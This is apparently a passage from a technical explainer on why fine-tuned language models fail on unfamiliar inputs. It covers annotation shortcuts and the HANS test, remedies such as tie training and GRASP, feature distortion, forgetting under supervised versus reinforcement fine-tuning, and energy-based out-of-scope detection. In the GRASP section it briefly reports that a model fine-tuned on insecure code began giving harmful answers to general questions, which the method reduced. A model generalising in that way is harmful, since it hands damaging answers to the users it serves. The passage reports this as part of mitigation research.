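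A model can also come to rely on a shortcut that is less predictive than a harder feature. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work that found that gradient descent, the standard training method, fits easy features first. Examples that a model already gets right with high confidence have little effect on its weights, so once an easy shortcut accounts for most of the training data, little training signal remains for a harder feature such as word order.

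### Guessing the label from half of the input

Real shortcuts often come from the way people build a dataset. One example is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To collect examples, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label.

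In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed that the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone, even though it depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. They trained a simple classifier, based on single words and word pairs, on only the hypotheses. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions, and about 53% on MultiNLI (usually shortened to MNLI), which covers several genres. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

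The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction quickly, many of them added a negation such as "nobody" or "never". For an entailment, they replaced details with general words, such as "animal" for "dog". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a plausible reason or purpose, which made the sentence longer. Some habits may have come from the instructions. The sample entailment in the SNLI guidelines was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly linked to the entailment label.

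Gururangan and colleagues then split the test data into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models that read both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The clues in the hard examples point to the wrong label, and some of these examples may be difficult for other reasons too. The 72.7% score is still far above guessing, so the models were using the premise as well as the clues.

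The problem extends beyond these two datasets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets, and on six of them a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the clues stronger. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the machine-written data, compared with 72% on the human-written data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the output, and removing such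 repetitions might produce cleaner data.

### HANS

An inference model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis can still take a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that these models relied on three simple rules about shared words, and built a test set called HANS to test this.

- Lexical overlap: a premise implies any hypothesis made entirely from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor".
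- Subsequence: a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule. All three work well on MNLI. Of its 392,702 training pairs, 2,419 have a hypothesis made entirely from words in the premise, and 89% of those are labeled entailment. The other 261 break the lexical overlap rule, but a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model could get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping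 the first.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They also tried to rule out other explanations for failure. Any noun could plausibly go with any verb, so a model could not answer by judging which sentence sounded more likely. Every verb appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each grammatical pattern that the test required. They placed each pair under the narrowest rule that covered it. They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment", so random guessing would score 50%.

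They fine-tuned BERT, one of the strongest models of the time, on MNLI. It scored 84% on the MNLI test set and did as follows on HANS:

| Rule | MNLI pairs that fit the rule | MNLI pairs that break it | BERT on HANS pairs labelled entailment | BERT on HANS pairs labelled non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

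BERT answered "entailment" for nearly every pair in HANS, as the rules predict. Splitting its accuracy by label shows this pattern, while its overall accuracy of about 55% looks like guessing. Three older types of model without this kind of pretraining showed the same pattern, mostly with even lower scores on the non-entailment pairs.

BERT did not always follow the shortcut rules. It recognised about half the cases where a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true. But it scored 0% on the simplest test of word order, where the subject and object swap places ("The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor").

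HANS sentences are stilted, and people find them harder than MNLI sentences. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so general difficulty does not explain why BERT failed on only one.

A lack of ability doesn't explain BERT's use of shortcuts well. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that the pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. The fine-tuning data rarely required that skill.

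### Why counterexamples help and more of the same data does not

In the shop example, the weights 1.73 and 2.94 depend only on how often each feature agrees with the label. A million more reviews from the same source would make the estimates of these weights more precise but would not change the weights.

Adding counterexamples to the training set changes how often the app line agrees with the label. Suppose the shop adds reviews in which the line points to the wrong label and the wording is as reliable as before. Once these reviews make up more than 10.5% of the training set, the line agrees with the label less than 85% of the time across the whole set, so its weight falls below 1.73 and the best classifier follows the wording. If the line instead appears at random in the added reviews, they need to make up more than 22% for the same effect.

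McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% (rounded to the nearest point) for every rule and both labels, and its MNLI score was almost unchanged (84.4% compared with 84.1%).

A model could get this result by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. BERT often transferred what it had learned. Its accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped rose from 0% to 100%, although the added data contained no such swaps. In other cases it learned a new shortcut. When every passive sentence in the added data was labelled non-entailment, its accuracy on passives that were entailments fell from 100% to 0%. Before the extra training, BERT accepted as entailed all the clauses after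 words such as "because", which was correct, and about half of those after words such as "unless", which was wrong. When the added data left out both kinds, it rejected nearly all of them, which was correct only for "unless".

On a different dataset of comparative sentences, written by another research group, accuracy on non-entailment examples also rose, from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Counterexamples therefore have to vary in everything except the shortcut, or the model may learn whatever else they have in common.

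### Remedies for a known shortcut

Reweighting gets a similar effect from the existing data. The shop could count each review with a misleading app line 19 times, because the other reviews are 19 times as common. The line would then agree with the label half the time, and the model would give it a weight of zero. In the coloured-digit experiment, a method that reweighted the images by colour reached 75% accuracy, the most that the digit's shape allows, both before and after the reversal.

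Developers can also delete examples that the shortcut makes too easy. *HypoNLI* (2020) proposes this for inference data, along with adversarial training to remove the bias. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deletion can create a new shortcut. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailment examples and becomes a clue to those labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels.

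Counterfactual data are edited copies of training examples. The shop could take each review, add the app line if it is missing or delete it if it is present, and keep the label. Across the originals and the copies, the line would carry no information about the label. Such edits are easy for a fixed phrase but harder for a property such as formality, because changing the tone may also change the meaning.

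Group-robust training changes the quantity that training minimises. The developer divides the data into groups, and the method minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y) | group g]

If the examples are grouped by whether the app line agrees with the label, a classifier that follows the app line is right on every example where they agree and wrong on every example where they disagree. A classifier that follows the wording is right on 85% of each group, so it has higher accuracy on its worst group.

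Group-robust training depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are data sources and a shortcut works in all of them, using it reduces error even in the worst-off group. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a test with coloured digits from two sources. When the colours changed, the worst-case error rate was about 95% for ordinary training and 90% for group-robust training, compared with 50% for guessing.

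Another method needs less compute because it keeps the fine-tuned network and retrains only the last layer, on data without the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), the retrained model nearly matched one trained on data with no link between colour and label, as long as the link in the original training data was weaker than 95%. The original network must therefore have learned the digit shapes as well as the colours, much as BERT could represent subjects and objects.

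All of these methods require knowing the shortcut, or at least having data in which it fails. A partial workaround is to train one classifier, then train a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the shop's data, those are exactly the 5% of reviews with a misleading app line. In real data, they would also include mislabelled and ambiguous texts, and the extra weight would make the second classifier fit them too.

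### Shortcuts in the training of chatbots

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot through post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example responses and training on preferences between responses, and the model can learn shortcuts from both.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives an example from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a score of 3 or 4. The model learned this correlation and lost accuracy on test reviews where it was reversed. To prevent this, the researchers added an instruction to the training prompts that told the model to rely on the shortcut, then left it out in testing. The best such instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. A likely reason is that the instruction already produces the behaviour, so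 training changes the weights less to produce it. The method requires the developer to identify the shortcut and name it in the instruction.

In preference training, people or models compare two responses to the same prompt. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In their simplified model, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses, so it weights features much as the review classifier does.

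Take one genuine feature, such as correctness, and one shortcut, such as length. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average differences in correctness and length between preferred and rejected responses, scaled so that each squared difference averages 1. Let ρ be the average product of the two differences. For small differences in score, their general solution makes the weight on length proportional to

(μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

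Length gets a nonzero weight if preferred responses are longer on average (μ_s is not zero). It can also get one when they are not longer on average, if differences in length correlate with differences in correctness (ρ is not zero). The weight is zero only if the two effects cancel.

This formula does not include the number of examples. Moya and colleagues divide the loss of performance in use into an estimation error and an error from the distribution shift. A larger training set reduces only the estimation error.

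Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut and labels one of each pair as preferred at random. Any preference based on the shortcut is then wrong half the time on these pairs, which pushes its weight towards zero. If a share α of the data consists of ordinary preferences, and the shortcut differences have variance λ₀ in those and σ² in the ties, the remaining weight is at most

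αλ₀ / [αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²]

of the original. With one tie for every three ordinary pairs and σ² five times λ₀, that is 37.5%.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model that chose between fictional hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and three other details did not affect quality but correlated with it in the training data.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
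|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties help most. A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally, so they selected the ties whose responses were scored most differently by a model trained without ties. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. On a task where the number of emojis was the shortcut, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Both tasks are artificial, and the researchers made the ties by altering details they knew to be irrelevant.

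With real responses, somebody has to judge that two are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a post about the first of these papers, the method's developers accept that it cannot improve a model beyond the best judgement available. If an answer that looks good fools careful reviewers, ties based on their opinions will not correct the error.

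*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie against the shortcut instead of at random, and weights the ties to cancel the average bias in the ordinary pairs. This corrects for μ_s but not for ρ, and it requires the style differences to be similar in the two sets of pairs.

Preference data written by models may contain more shortcuts. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that shortcuts are more likely when the data comes from few such pairs of models than when it comes from a large and varied pool.

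A developer may not know what the shortcut is. For this case, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose a method called GRASP in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tune the model once and find the single strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix, a matrix uvᵀ given by its top singular vectors. They then discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, removing that pattern from the gradient G at every step:

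G ← G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

One test used financial advice from Reddit, in which 70% of the documents leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 34% to 47%, but with GRASP it rose only to 40%. In another test, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to general questions. GRASP reduced these from 4% of coherent answers to none, while the model's score on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%.

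GRASP assumes that the unwanted property pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and more strongly than the task does. This is plausible for a tone or political slant that runs through a whole dataset, but much less so for the word-overlap rule in MNLI, which applies to 0.6% of the training pairs. GRASP would probably miss that shortcut, which HANS exposed.

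## How updating the weights distorts pretrained features

A fine-tuned model can do badly on new kinds of text even if its training data contain no shortcut. Training changes how the network represents the texts it trains on, but may not make a matching change for other texts. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They proved that it occurs in a simple linear model and found supporting evidence in image classifiers. The evidence from language models is much less favourable to their explanation, though it suggests that staying close to the pretrained model often helps.

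### Why features change for some inputs and not others

In the theory, a model consists of a feature extractor B, which comes from pretraining, and a head v, the output layer that turns features into a prediction. Both are linear, so the prediction for an input x is vᵀBx. Linear probing freezes B and trains only v, while fine-tuning trains both, usually starting with v random or set to zero.

For one training example with label y and squared error, the gradient with respect to B is

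∂(vᵀBx − y)² / ∂B = 2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

A training step of size η subtracts η times this matrix from B. The features of any other input u are Bu, so they change by

−2η (vᵀBx − y)(x · u) v

Training on an input x changes the features of another input u in proportion to their overlap, x · u. If u is orthogonal to every training input, its features never change. The features of familiar inputs do change, and training fits the head to the changed features. As a result, the head no longer suits the unchanged features of unfamiliar inputs.

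### A case with two inputs

Suppose x₁ measures how favourable a text is in words typical of product reviews, and x₂ does the same for words typical of tweets. The true sentiment is y = x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced one feature, B = (1, 1), which weights the two vocabularies equally, and the head v starts at 0. The only training example is the review (1, 0), with label 1.

Linear probing raises v to 1. The model then predicts x₁ + x₂, which is right for every input.

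Fine-tuning changes both v and b, the first entry of B. The second entry stays at 1 because the training example has x₂ = 0. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small training steps,

dv/dt = −2(vb − 1)b and db/dt = −2(vb − 1)v

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal, so v² − b² stays constant at its starting value, 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when vb = 1. Substituting v = 1/b gives b⁴ − b² − 1 = 0, so b² = 1.618, b = 1.272 and v = 0.786.

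The fine-tuned model is right about the review, but for the tweet (0, 1) it predicts 0.786 instead of 1. The tweet is still correctly classified as positive, but the same error can flip the sign of a prediction when the two vocabularies disagree. For the input (−0.9, 1), the true sentiment is slightly positive at 0.1, while the fine-tuned model predicts −0.9 + 0.786, or about −0.11.

Adding the tweet to the training data would help, because the model could then fit both examples only by predicting x₁ + x₂. Adding more reviews with x₂ = 0 would not help. Stopping early would not help either, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.786 and the prediction for the tweet rises with it.

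### The general result and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning that holds at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here w is the true weight vector on the inputs, k is the number of features, and ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones. The angle θ measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions that the training inputs lack, and σ measures how much the new data vary in the direction where they vary least. φ measures the mismatch between the starting head v₀ and the ideal head v*, with φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|. A random or zero head is usually far from v*, which makes φ large.

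The result depends on three conditions. The pretrained features must be good, because a large ε makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The shift must be large, meaning that the new data vary in directions absent from the training inputs. The model must also be overparameterised, meaning that the training inputs span fewer than d − k dimensions, where d is the dimension of the input space. Even a very large dataset can meet this last condition if all of its texts are alike.

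Under similar conditions, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On the original distribution, fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect because, unlike linear probing, it can adjust them to fit the training data.

When the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning can also outperform linear probing out of distribution by luck. If B starts at (1, 1.3) in the two-input case, linear probing predicts 1.3 for the tweet. Fine-tuning ends with the same v as before and predicts 1.02, because its distortion happens to cancel most of the error left by pretraining.

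### Tests on image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten shifts in image data, such as from sketches to photographs and from satellite images of North America to those of Africa and Europe. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy in-distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average accuracy out of distribution (59.3% against 66.2%).

Linear probing scored higher than fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The two exceptions were other researchers' replications of the original test sets, so the shift was small. The largest difference was for models trained on sketches, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Fine-tuning was also worse in-distribution there, so distortion under shift may not fully explain that result.

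The researchers also tested the theory's conditions. With features from a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning beat linear probing on new animal types by 71% to 66%. When they used the OOD test data to choose when to stop training each method, fine-tuning's average rose only to 61.3%, well below linear probing's 67.1%.

Direct measurements of the features gave weaker support. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved farther, as the linear theory predicts, but the OOD features still moved 89% as far. In the theory, features outside the training directions don't move at all.

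### Linear probing followed by fine-tuning

If a badly aligned head causes the distortion, a better starting head should reduce it. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing followed by fine-tuning, or LP-FT. The developer first trains only the head, which takes little compute, then trains the whole network from that point. In the two-input case, the first stage sets v to 1, which leaves no training error, so the second stage changes nothing.

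On the image tests, LP-FT averaged 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% out of distribution, better than either method alone. In the dataset above, it also moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason why features move less. Linear probing makes the head's weights much larger. On Amazon reviews, their norm (overall size) rose from about 1 to 120. During fine-tuning, features change at a rate proportional to this norm, but the effect of those changes on the output is proportional to its square. A model with a large head can therefore fit the data with only small changes to its features. A large head can also make the model overconfident, though dividing all the scores by a suitable constant corrects most of this. On one inference dataset,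 this reduced the calibration error from 21.7 to 5.5 points.

### A test on sentiment classification

Tomihari and Sato also tested these methods on sentiment data from BOSS. They gave RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, a new output layer and trained it on 3,000 Amazon reviews, so the random-head argument should apply.

They included LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it:

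W = W₀ + BA

In this formula, B and A are thin matrices whose product has a low rank r. For a 768 × 768 matrix and the rank of 8 that they used, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%. The added matrices are called an adapter.

| Method | Feature movement on Amazon | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | Tweets | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0 | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
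| Fine-tuning | 19.4 | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 86.1% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 72.9% |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 2.2 | 88.2% | 43.4% | 48.8% | 72.3% |

The main result from images did not hold for RoBERTa. Linear probing did worse than fine-tuning on all three OOD sets, by 16 points on SST, probably because RoBERTa's frozen features are not good enough for the theory to apply. On a separate inference task, a linear head on those features scored 58%, compared with 75% for fine-tuning. RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in missing words, and the network may contain the information needed for sentiment in a form that a linear head cannot use.

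Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT is more robust than fine-tuning, but its average over the three OOD sets was only 0.7 points higher, and runs with different random seeds typically varied by one to three points. LP-FT kept the features more than eight times closer to their pretrained values, so its gain should have been much larger if feature movement were the main cause of the OOD errors. Linear probing followed by LoRA moved the features just as little and did worse out of distribution than ordinary fine-tuning.

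As with images, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of OOD texts almost as far as those of familiar ones. The distance was 16.8 to 18.4 on the three OOD sets and 19.4 on Amazon reviews. Tweets and reviews share most of their common words and pass through the same layers, so changes made for one also affect the other.

### Models that keep their pretrained output layer

The random-head argument applies even less to models that answer in words, because their output layer comes from pretraining. When a developer fine-tunes such a model to answer "great" or "terrible", that layer is already roughly aligned with the task. In the two-input case, starting the head at 0.9 instead of 0 gives a final prediction of 0.954 for the tweet, which reduces the error from 0.21 to 0.05.

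*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses training that stays near the pretrained weights. The change in the model's output for a text x is then approximately

f(x) − f₀(x) ≈ Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) aᵢ

Here f₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and aᵢ depends on the training errors. K measures the similarity between two texts; it is determined by the pretrained model and stays fixed during training. The paper cites an earlier proof that fine-tuning with a prompt can behave this way under certain conditions, and that a meaningful prompt is important for this.

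According to this formula, fine-tuning doesn't change the model's prediction for a text with no similarity to any training example. That prediction is arbitrary if the head is new and random, but with a reused output layer and a sensible prompt, it is the answer the model would have given when prompted before fine-tuning, which may be quite good.

But reusing the output layer does not prevent large losses under shift. Yuan and colleagues' T5-large classifier reused it through hand-written templates and still did badly on tweets. The main cause must be something other than a new output layer, such as shortcuts or a difference in what "neutral" means.

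### Low-rank adapters and forgetting

Much recent work measures forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. Forgetting affects tasks other than the one the model was fine-tuned on, while distribution shift often involves the same task on a different kind of text. They are related because both involve inputs that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

Fine-tuning can cause severe forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on nutrition data reduced the share of non-food queries it acknowledged from 99.6% to 10.7%. Using the fine-tuned model's output as context reduced the forgetting and preserved the new skills.

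The workshop paper *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* argues that training only selected parts of a model preserves pretrained information. Adapters are the most common way to do this with language models. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared one such method, LoRA, with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned the new material substantially less well but kept more of the model's other abilities. The weight changes in full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow.

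*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less. With large learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning. The models that forgot most had "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the new weight matrices that have no close match in the pretrained ones. Scaling these directions down reduced forgetting without harming performance on the new task, which suggests that they help cause forgetting.

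The sentiment results above fit the same trade-off. LoRA was about three points better than full fine-tuning on tweets and about three points worse on Amazon reviews. But in question answering, adapters were no more robust than full fine-tuning.

Adapters can also make a model worse in a new domain. Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes (2025), in *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, trained adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise scientific, medical, legal and news texts, changing less than 1% of the weights. Experts compared summaries from adapters trained on other domains with those from the same model without an adapter. They preferred the adapter's summary in 2% of scientific cases, 18% of medical, 16% of news and 10% of legal ones. Merging may be partly to blame, because the listed cross-domain systems all combined two or three adapters. Merging lowered scores even within a domain. On scientific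 articles, the best single adapter scored 0.27 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, while a merged pair from the same domain scored 0.17.

Limiting the size of the adapter's weights may help. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined this limit with a penalty on changes in meaning when the input contained typos or paraphrases. Their summarisation models became more robust to such edits and transferred better to other datasets, though the result does not show how much each part contributed. Developers can also keep a model near its starting point by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

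### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is an alternative to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. In RL, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a substantial part.

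They found that the best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's outputs had changed on the new task:

E[KL(π₀‖π)] = E[Σ_y π₀(y | x) log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))], with x drawn from the new task

Here π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of answer y, and π(y | x) is the new model's. In a small experiment with images, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's internal features explained only 52% to 55%, and changes in its weights 34% to 58%. With language models, the same output-based quantity explained 71%. This is further evidence that the amount the features change is a poor predictor of forgetting.

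The small experiment also suggests why RL forgets less. The model saw a handwritten digit, and any answer of the same parity counted as correct. Suppose that for an even digit the original model answers "2" 40% of the time, "4" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. The smallest change that makes it always correct keeps the two-to-one ratio, so it answers "2" 67% of the time and "4" 33% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, RL converges to the correct solution closest to the original model in this sense. SFT on labels that were always "4" would push the model to answer "4" every time, a larger change that is no more accurate.

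SFT can avoid the problem if its labels are close to what the model would already output. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the correct labels that required the smallest change, SFT caused less forgetting than RL.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. RL training often includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of their tests. The important factor was that the model learned from its own current answers. SFT on correct answers the original model had generated before training still caused forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and took less computation than full RL.

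A model can forget an earlier task even if its features don't change. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse a classifier with fixed features and several ways of expressing each answer, such as "4" and "four". The teacher is always right but prefers some expressions. SFT teaches the classifier this preference along with the task, which can raise a favoured expression's score so much that the classifier chooses it on inputs where its meaning is wrong. They proved that if the classifier starts out perfect on an earlier task, SFT causes errors on that task over some initial period of training, while RL causes none. The proof assumes, among other things, that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other.

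This argument and the parity example both depend on a task having several correct outputs. A classifier that must answer with exactly one word per class has only one correct output for each training text, so RL may have less of an advantage there. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, instruction following and other tasks with long answers.

RL's advantage over SFT is also less clear for distribution shift than for forgetting. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. OOD accuracy peaked early in SFT and then fell, while ID accuracy kept rising. RL recovered much of the loss but generally did not exceed the early peak. For the Llama model, RL helped only when it started partway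 through SFT, when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rules.

They found the same pattern after training on mathematics. The OOD column below averages six other benchmarks, including science questions, instruction following and safety, so it mainly measures forgetting.

| Model and stage | Mathematics (ID) | Other benchmarks (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, at SFT's OOD peak | 59.7 | 55.3 |
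| Qwen-2.5-7B, end of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after RL | 62.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, at SFT's OOD peak | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, end of SFT | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, after RL | 50.8 | 43.6 |

The comparison somewhat favours early SFT, because Jin and colleagues chose the peak using the OOD scores, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. For the 7-billion-parameter model, RL came within a point of that peak and scored three points higher on mathematics. A developer with only ID data could not have found the peak, since loss and accuracy on held-out ID examples were still improving when OOD accuracy began to fall.

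## Inputs outside the training classes and false confidence

A fine-tuned classifier will also receive texts that fit none of its labels. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) point out that a virtual assistant will inevitably get such requests, since most users don't know exactly what it can do. They call a request out-of-scope if it matches none of the intents, or actions, that the assistant supports.

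Take a bank's assistant with three intents: checking a balance, transferring money and reporting a lost card. A customer asks, "How much rain will we get tomorrow?" The network computes a score, or logit, for each intent, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The probabilities of the three intents add up to one, so the most probable intent gets at least a third, and the assistant acts on it. Its probability may be much higher. If "how much" occurs mostly in balance requests, fine-tuning makes the phrase strong evidence for that intent, because the training data contain no questions about rain, and the assistant replies with the customer's balance.

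### Top probability and energy

The simplest detector flags a text when its highest probability falls below a threshold. It needs only the classifier's output, but softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Suppose the logits are (4, 1, 0) for the rain question and (14, 11, 10) for "How much money is in my savings account?" The highest probability for the rain question is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 94%

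It is also 94% for the savings request, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

This energy is −4.07 for the rain question and −14.07 for the savings request, so a detector that flags texts with energy above −10 would flag only the rain question. Adding the largest logit to the energy gives the logarithm of the top probability, which is −0.07 for both texts, so the difference between them disappears. Energy works with any trained classifier that exposes its logits.

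A text with low energy is not necessarily familiar. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar texts by raising the correct label's logit, but an unfamiliar text with the same strong features gets a large logit too. The training loss also does not directly control the overall size of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them.

### Measuring a detector

A detector has to score each text separately, unlike a monitor that compares a whole week's traffic with the training data. AUROC, also called ROC-AUC, is here the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar text as more suspicious than a random familiar one.

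The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) measures a detector's performance at a single threshold, which is useful because an operator has to pick one. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar inputs, then measured the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. Other researchers set it so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags.

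Using energy instead of top probability reduced Liu and colleagues' average FPR95 from 51% to 33% on six sets of unfamiliar images, although top probability had the higher AUROC on two of them. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports that energy also separates unsupported requests from supported ones better than softmax scores do.

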